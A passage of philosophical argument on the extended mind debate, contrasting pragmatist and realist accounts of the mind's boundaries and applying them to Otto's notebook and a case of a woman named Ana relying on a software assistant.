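Some philosophers go further and draw the boundary of the mind wherever it is useful, or hold that it shifts with what people are doing. Heersmink and Sutton find the search for necessary and sufficient conditions less productive than studying how a resource changes the way people remember and think. *From Representation to Enactment* (Carl, Mizowaki and colleagues, 2025), which discusses translators working with dictionaries and software, describes the mind's boundaries as temporary and open to negotiation. On this view, the mind emerges from the interaction of brain, body and surroundings, so there is no need to decide what "extends".

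Realists reply that even if we choose which question to ask, the answer doesn't depend on us. Kaplan argues that experiments give an objective basis for separating the parts of a mechanism from its background conditions. Whether altering Otto's notebook changes where he walks doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Clark and Chalmers are also realists of a kind. They care little whether people would ordinarily say that Otto has a belief, and argue that a wider notion of belief would come closer to a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature and supports good explanations. *Patrolling the mind's boundaries* uses the same standard against them, arguing that beliefs that don't adjust to new information are less useful for predicting what people will do.

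The realists are right that a boundary isn't as good as any other just because it suits someone's purpose. If it were, the software company could call the assistant part of Ana when it gave bad advice, so that the mistake was hers, and call it a product when closing her account. Someone who gives separate verdicts can prevent this by choosing the question before looking at the results and then keeping to the same standard.

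But realism doesn't guarantee that there is only one boundary. The questions of what explains Ana's decisions and what she knows can both have objective answers, yet the assistant may count as part of her cognition for one question and as a tool for the other. Clark and Chalmers allow that in intermediate cases the answer may be indeterminate or may vary with the standards of the context. A realist who wants a single verdict needs to show that one of these questions is more fundamental than the others, perhaps because the best cognitive science depends on it.
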